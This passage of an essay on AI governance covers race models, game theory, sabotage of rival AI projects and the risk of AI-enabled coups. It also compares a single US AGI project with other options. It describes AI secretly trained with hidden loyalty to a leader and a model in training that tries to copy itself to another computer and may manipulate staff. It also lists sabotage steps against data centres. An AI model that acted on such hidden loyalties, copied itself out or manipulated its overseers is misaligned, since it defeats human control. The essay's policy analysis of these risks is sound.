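These percentages are not forecasts. The 0 per cent in the table, for example, depends on the model's assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that at any speed, ending the race will help much less.

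### What if the merger provokes a rival?

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) only through their product, *e* × *n*. A race between companies is therefore easy to compare with a race between states.

If five American companies have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60 per cent. Suppose the government merges them, and a foreign government responds by starting its own project. There are now two teams instead of five, but each fears that the other will dominate it, so enmity rises to 1. The risk is now 50 per cent, slightly lower than before. If the companies' enmity had been only 0.3, the merger would have raised the risk from 33 per cent to 50. At a starting enmity of 0.4, it would have left the risk unchanged.

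AI executives can be rude about one another, but few of them would call a competitor's safe and successful product a catastrophe. Governments that expect conquest might. So if the foreign project exists only because of the merger, the merger could easily make things worse. If the foreign government is already racing as hard as it can, the merger has nothing left to provoke and should reduce the risk. (The model can't represent this mixed case exactly, because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity.)

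A merger could also widen the leading team's lead. In a model of the race where everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of hostility between teams. Against a fully hostile rival, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and doubling the lead doubles the safety level. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computers might be worth about a year of progress, and a project could spend that year on safety.

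Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a large lead could itself be dangerous. They assume, as supporters of an American project do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished, because a limited strike on data centres could look less risky than permanent defeat.

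They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely because the project would use so many chips and so much electricity. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

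Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. People often treat an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
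|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| State A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If State A thinks State B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. An inspection system could therefore be quite unreliable and still make holding back the better choice.

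This result depends on setting the payoff for racing alone at 2. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, would presumably value winning much more. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state that cared only about its own payoff would race even if it fully trusted the other side not to.

Katzke and Futerman argue that to benefit from winning the race, a state must avoid three dangers: a war, losing control of the AI, and a takeover of the country by the people who run the project. If it had a 70 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would have a 34 per cent chance of avoiding all three. A payoff of 12 for winning would then become an expected payoff of about 4, well below the 10 for mutual restraint. Someone who put each chance at 95 per cent would expect a little over 10 and might still want to race. The disagreement is therefore mostly about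 how likely these dangers are, which game theory can't settle.

A state can also have a selfish reason to race even if it takes the dangers seriously. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead.

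### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to dominance. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. A rival could escalate in roughly five steps.

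1. Spy on the developers' messages, phones and buildings.
2. Secretly damage training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They oppose an American Manhattan Project for this reason. They picture a desert compound that satellites could see, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. Burying the computers would make construction three to five times longer and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could still attack the project during the digging.

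This conflicts with the racing model, in which a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a bigger lead also gives the rival more reason to attack.

Private AI projects are also at risk of sabotage. A foreign government that fears an American superintelligence is unlikely to be reassured by private ownership, particularly if the Pentagon is a customer. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that large companies already have several "AI Manhattan Projects" under way. A government project might still be more provocative, because it would make the AI's purpose explicit. It would also put more of the country's computers and researchers in one place, where a single attack could do more damage.

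The standoff may be less stable than the nuclear one. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a training run can fail for many ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this useful cover for a saboteur. But they also want each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage it, and secret attacks are a poor way to show that. A government that can't tell sabotage from a bug may blame a rival for its own mistake, or miss the warning and carry on.

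They therefore propose inspections and agreement on which projects count as dangerous. They also want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

### Two governments or a dozen companies

In a more hopeful argument for state control, Tomasik suggested that two governments may find it easier to bargain than a dozen companies. Two governments form a single pair, while twelve companies form 66, and any of the twelve can spoil an agreement. Governments also have diplomats, spies who can check what the other side is doing, and long experience with arms treaties. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law.

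But Washington and Beijing could strike this bargain without a merger, because each could impose the agreed limit on its own companies by law. Governments can agree on exhaust standards without owning the car makers. A merger would make it easier for a government to know exactly what its own side was doing, and perhaps to stop it quickly, and would leave its rival fewer places to inspect. These advantages are real but smaller than the difference between 66 pairs and one.

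The merger could also make people less willing to negotiate limits on AI. Companies want to sell products, and many would accept a limit that also bound their competitors. The head of a national project with a large budget for beating China has less reason to recommend an agreement that would make the project unnecessary.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. The lawmakers voted 190–0 to end martial law, and it was over within hours.

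A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs thousands of people to help, or at least to stay out of the way. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, police have to arrest opponents, and clerks have to keep paying the soldiers. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan, or work slowly.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems fly the drones, watch the cameras and run the offices, a leader no longer needs the people who used to do those jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace staff with AI loyal to him personally. Somebody could secretly train AI to serve him, so that it seemed to obey the law until he tried to seize power. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing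 weapons.

Unlike a company's chief executive, a president already commands the armed forces. He can replace people with machines through ordinary orders, each of which may look like a sensible saving, and he can classify his plans. The courts, the legislature, elections and the officers below him are supposed to stop him. Of these checks, AI most directly weakens the officers. A judge can still rule against him, but the ruling depends on people to enforce it.

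A chief executive has no army, so to seize power she would probably need to hide loyalty to herself in AI systems she sold to the government, or get so far ahead that nobody could resist her. The state can arrest her, her engineers may notice something odd in the training data, and other companies may have models good enough to find the hidden loyalty or defend against an attack. But a corporate board is a weak check on a founder who controls most of the votes, and some of the outside checks work only if the company isn't too far ahead.

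A single state project would combine these two dangers. The person running it would have both the chief executive's access to the AI and official authority over its military uses. Rival companies could no longer test the project's models against their own, and no independent company would be left to refuse the government's requests, as Anthropic did.

Katzke and Futerman think that the AI itself would have to refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier should, by following constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. This would help if it worked, but somebody has to choose the principles and check that the training succeeded. In a secret project, those people might answer to the person whose orders the AI is meant to refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that an army might not want a weapon that decides which orders are lawful.

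One advantage of merging is that a single project would be easier to audit thoroughly. If eight companies are building very powerful AI, eight groups of engineers have a chance to hide a loyalty in it, and inspectors have to check all eight. But if the audit of a single project failed, nobody else would have comparable AI. I would therefore prefer eight companies to one project, even if that project had a very good inspector.

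The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that even the few congressional leaders who knew about the project learned very little. Vice President Harry Truman found out what it was only after President Franklin Roosevelt died.

### What could one project do more carefully?

Companies have to consider their competitors when deciding whether to stop development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives the example of Anthropic's safety policy, which in 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could list dangerous capabilities and stop when a model showed any of them, without falling behind a domestic rival.

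The report draws on interviews with experts and proposes seven safety features for a centralised project: rules for passing warnings upwards, procedures for pausing, an independent board, internal auditors, a team for dealing with foreign rivals, research on verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. It takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

The pause procedure is the most concrete. Suppose an engineer on the night shift sees that a model in training is trying to copy itself to another computer. Without needing her manager's permission, she contacts a designated colleague, whose job is to stop the training run when any member of the technical staff asks. That colleague stays away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have an hour to justify the stop to the auditors and the risk team,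 and the matter could reach the board and a senior official a few hours later. A longer pause needs more senior approval, and only the board can make the final decision on whether to resume. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar right to stop the production line.

A spy could use such a rule to delay the project. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour would limit the delay.

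The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training begins, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to new systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. The board would need more than a simple majority to let the work continue. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that a large meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

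Nobody can yet make a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* accepts this and concludes that a project that followed its rules would probably have to pause. That pause would be the real test of the proposal, because a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead of China would have to leave its computers idle, perhaps for years, until its own experts could prove that the next step was safe.

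### Why a state might not use its lead for safety

A military project might want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause. A company that finds its chatbot can break into power stations has a problem, but a cyber command could use the same ability as a weapon, and its officers may want to improve it. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point against voluntary pauses between countries, and it applies equally to a project run by an army.

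Secrecy makes it harder to correct mistakes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) blames secrecy for some of the worst panics of the Cold War. Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", and Soviet officials feared they were behind in biological weapons. In each case, too few people could see the evidence and question it. If the leaders of a secret AI project believed China was three months behind, they might cancel safety tests, and outsiders would have no way to correct them if the gap was really two years.

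High security might also require the project's staff to give up their phones at the door, work in windowless rooms and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research, and it would presumably drive away some safety researchers.

The original Manhattan Project took at least one catastrophic risk seriously. Some of its scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

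The comparison is slightly unfair to the officials, because Compton's colleagues had equations that could more or less rule out the disaster, and AI researchers have nothing as good. The leaders of a state project could easily be as careful as Compton and still have to guess at the risk.

The board might help, but only if it could resist the president. The proposal would give it legal authority from Congress and let the president order an immediate halt. A president who wanted to continue could be more of a problem. If he could replace the board's members, the requirement for a large majority would constrain him only until he had appointed enough of his own.

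### Should there be one Western project?

Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The comparison covered racing, concentration of power and protection against theft.

Forethought found it unclear whether a single project would reduce racing or improve security. It would end the competition between Western companies, but it might also persuade China to try harder. A government could bring more resources to guarding the AI, but a national project would also attract more determined thieves. The one clear difference was that a single project would concentrate power more, and Forethought tentatively concluded that it would probably be worse.

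This seems right, but the conclusion depends on what would happen without a merger. Having several projects protects people from an overly powerful leader only if the projects stay roughly level. If one company is going to pull far ahead anyway, the choice is between a powerful company and a powerful government, and a democratic government at least has to hold elections. The case for several projects is also weaker if safety requires a pause, competing companies won't pause voluntarily, and no law makes them.

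### Alternatives to a single state project

A government could get some of the benefits of a merger in other ways.

| Arrangement | Racing | Concentration of power | Care in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single state project | Ends the domestic race; may provoke a foreign one | Highest, because one chain of command controls everything | Could pause easily, but secrecy and military aims may prevent it |
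| Several regulated companies | Domestic race continues above a legal minimum of safety | Lowest, if the companies stay roughly level | Depends on regulators who can keep up |
| Open global investment | Gives foreign rivals a share in success; they may still race | Divided between company and government | Similar to regulation; one company could pause more easily than several |
| Allied public-private partnership | Larger lead over China, and harder to use for a surprise attack | Allies and companies have some influence, but the US leads | More people to question decisions, and less pressure to hurry |

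Regulation can do much of what a merger is supposed to do for safety. In the racing model, if the law required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.7, the risk could not exceed 30 per cent however many teams there were. Belfield describes how a government might enforce such a minimum. A company would have to assess the risks before a very large training run, and eventually get permission for it. If the company refused, the government could stop it from buying enough advanced chips. Only five to ten companies in the world would need this oversight.

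The minimum wouldn't bind foreign teams, and Bostrom doubts that ordinary domestic rule-making could keep up if AI started improving very quickly. He compares relying on it to running a military campaign by issuing regulations, when commanders need to use their judgement. He suggests regular meetings between companies and senior officials, or government representatives inside the companies. At some point such arrangements start to look like soft nationalisation.

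His own proposal, open global investment, would keep AGI development in one or more companies whose shares almost anyone in the world could buy. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. To make the promise believable, some data centres could be abroad, or a group of foreign governments could hold digital keys to shut down the American ones if enough of the group agreed.

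Bostrom, who helped build the racing model, is in effect trying to reduce *e*, the enmity between competing teams. A Chinese official whose government owned a tenth of the leading American company would have slightly less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom admits this is far from enough to make China give up its own projects today.

He also argues that his plan would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). An American project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal say. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92.

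That is a small difference between two extremely unequal arrangements, and unequal voting rights could erase it. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, founders hold shares that carry 1,000 votes each. If those shares made up 1 per cent of the company and every other share carried one vote, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely spread as well, and this matters far more for limiting anyone's power than who gets the profits.

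An allied public-private partnership would include companies and friendly governments, such as those of Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and partner countries that share the costs. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding war and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The national project comes last on avoiding a race, avoiding war and resistance to misuse.

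These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the case for the allied project's safety depends on the allies having real influence. He expects the US government to make the final decisions and only notify or consult its partners. Their main power would be to leave. Dutch and Taiwanese companies are essential for making the best chips, so their governments could seriously harm the project by leaving while it was still growing. Leaving would achieve much less once the AI was finished, because it would be on computers in the United States, under American guard.

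Belfield also argues that China would have less to fear from a partnership, because Washington would struggle to persuade several democracies to join a surprise attack without anyone finding out. But he also counts the partnership's clear lead over China as a strength. Even if several parliaments had to approve the coalition's budget, Beijing might see its control of most of the world's best chips as a bigger threat than one country.

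The partnership could at least start small. Belfield proposes one pilot training run, with more money only if it goes well and other projects joining later. Regulation can grow in steps too. A full merger is much harder to undo, because researchers can't forget what they learned about one another's methods, and the project's leaders would have a strong incentive to keep it together. A government unsure which arrangement is safest therefore has a good reason to try regulation first, provided it can still change course before the technology works.
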